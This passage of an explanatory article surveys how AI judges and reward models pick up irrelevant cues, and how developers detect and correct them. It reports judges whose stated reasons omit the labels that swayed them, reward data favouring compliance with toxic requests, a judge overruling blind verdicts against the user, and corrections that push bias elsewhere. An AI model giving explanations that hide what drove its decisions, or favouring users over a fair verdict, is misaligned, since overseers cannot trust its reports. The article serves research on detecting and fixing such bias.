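These ratings set the target for a simulation of public opinion. If the judge is meant to be impartial, they help explain where a shift came from. If the judge's scores shift by half a point and people's don't, adjusting the raters' labels to remove the effect of their reactions to smells is unlikely to fix the judge's shift.

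### Why asking for reasons is a weak test

Two studies suggest that an easier test, asking the judge why it chose an answer and seeing whether it mentions the cue, would miss most of the problem. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added made-up labels, for example that the first text was written in 2025 and the second in 1950, and then swapped them. GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72 per cent of the time when it was labelled 2025, and 42 per cent when it was labelled 1950. It also favoured texts labelled "human expert" over those labelled "unknown source". Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

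In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives some of the more striking results. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first text when the labels were swapped.

| Judge | Label | Texts | Shift | Explanations that mention the label |
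|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | date | stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | education | stories | 74 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B | date | factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | ethnicity | factual answers | −3 | 46% |

A judge's explanation doesn't reliably show whether the label affected its verdict. Claude 3 Haiku's result shows that a label can have an effect even when the explanation leaves it out, while Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in nearly half of its explanations although its choices hardly changed. The prompt also put the verdict before the reason, so the judges wrote their explanations after they had chosen.

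Some of these labels can be relevant. An answer from 1950 to a scientific question may be out of date, and an expert's answer may deserve more trust. These reasons are weaker when the judge is comparing short stories, and a judge with a good reason to consider the date should be able to give it.

The shifts are also net figures, so opposite changes cancel. GPT-4o's 30-point shift means that at least 30 of its 100 verdicts changed. Ten changes in favour of men and ten in favour of women would produce a shift of zero, so a small net shift doesn't show that a judge is insensitive to gender. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender because the gender labels produced net shifts of no more than 6 points.

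### Inspect the preference data

The tests so far need the developer to suspect a particular cue, but an audit of the preference data can suggest cues nobody had thought of. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two answers in each pair. It learned 32 features for each data set, about four of which applied to any one pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers calculated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

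The preferences a data set can measure are distinct from those its raters express. If the scene is equally dirty in both answers of every pair, the labels can't show whether raters care about dirt.

In one data set, raters were 34 percentage points less likely to prefer answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues think the raters disliked these answers because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant.

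An audit can also show what to fix. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request made an answer 31 points less likely to win, often because people preferred an answer that complied with a toxic request. The researchers swapped the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (random guessing would score 25 per cent), and its performance on other abilities did not fall.

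These features correlate with the raters' choices but may not have caused them. A summary with only 32 features will probably also miss a rare cue such as a foul smell, so the developer would have to search the data for pairs that differ in it. Examining features one at a time can also miss their combined effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that individual features had weak effects on a reward model's preferences, but that combinations of them mattered.

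### Inspect the model

Another approach is to look for the cue inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model that calculates its score from features people can interpret. One feature, which responds to text that offers guidance and support, has a small positive weight. In such a model, a developer could look for a feature that responds to dirt and read its weight.

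*One Bias After Another* describes a method for ordinary reward models that can remove a bias as well as find it. The researchers collect the model's activations for texts with a feature and for similar texts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. They then subtract the part of each activation that lies along that direction, just before the model calculates its score:

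new activations = activations − (p · activations) × p

This worked well for length in an older reward model, where the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the models' bias against answers that express uncertainty and, in some models, the tendency to favour answers because of their position in a list. After the length correction, the average accuracy of five reward models on a general test fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of less than 5 points was acceptable. That limit is generous, since only about 5 points separated the five best models on the test's leaderboard.

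The method failed when used to reduce agreement with users who were wrong, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks. Removing a disgust direction would carry a similar risk.

### Remove the cue before judging

The simplest way to stop a known cue from influencing an AI judge is to leave it out of the judge's input. This is more reliable than telling the judge to ignore the cue, which made little difference in Shaw and colleagues' experiment and can backfire.

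Christian and Mazor tested both approaches on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender, and compared each answer with the same model's blind answer, given when the prompt mentioned neither. GPT-4.1's answers differed from its blind answers by an average of 3.85 in log-odds, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance of "yes" to 98 per cent. Some of that difference may come from the change in wording, because the blind prompts also used "they" instead of "he" or "she".

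Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased the difference to 4.64, and asking what it would have decided without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These instructions partly reduced the average bias towards particular groups, so they would have looked modestly successful in a test that reported only signed shifts. Adding a redacted version to the conversation and telling the model to consider only that version still left a difference of 7.25, because the original remained in its input.

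Sending the redacted version to a fresh copy of the model does work, because that copy never receives the cue. Christian and Mazor then gave the fresh copy's blind verdict to the original copy, which usually followed it. In the disputes, GPT-4.1 overruled the blind verdict about a fifth of the time, and more often when that verdict went against the user. A developer can avoid this by using the blind verdict directly.

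Redaction has to be thorough. When the models wrote their own redacted prompts after being told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of them and Qwen2.5-7B in more than three quarters. Redaction also works only for cues that someone has thought of and can remove without losing relevant facts. For example, a developer can delete a smelly lorry from a story about a theft, but has to keep the smell in a complaint about a restaurant kitchen because it is relevant there.

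### Retrain the judge, then test it again

Developers can also retrain a reward model on counterfactual pairs, which modestly reduced disagreement with people in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. They trained the model to penalise the feature, but for a purely incidental cue it would make more sense to train it to give both versions the same score.

A successful correction can cause a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. The same training without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to give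 it lower scores.

The researchers prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has gone or moved elsewhere. A fixed set shows how the corrected reward model scores existing answers, but training leads the language model to write new ones. Their proof uses four cases that give identical results on the fixed set and differ only in the language model at the start of training. In the first, the correction succeeds. In the second, it helps overall but changes the model's reliance on another irrelevant feature. In the third, that reliance also changes, but the answers get no better or get worse. In the fourth, the correction goes too far.

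A published method for correcting length bias reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when the researchers pooled answers to many prompts. But training and selection compare answers to the same prompt. On that comparison, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

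*Reward Bias Substitution* therefore recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to select from their answers, and then measuring both the corrected feature and others. After correcting a judge's response to foul smells, a developer would check whether the trained model had started adding rats or stained carpets to its stories. The researchers reviewed 30 published studies of bias correction, and none reported enough to rule out this substitution.
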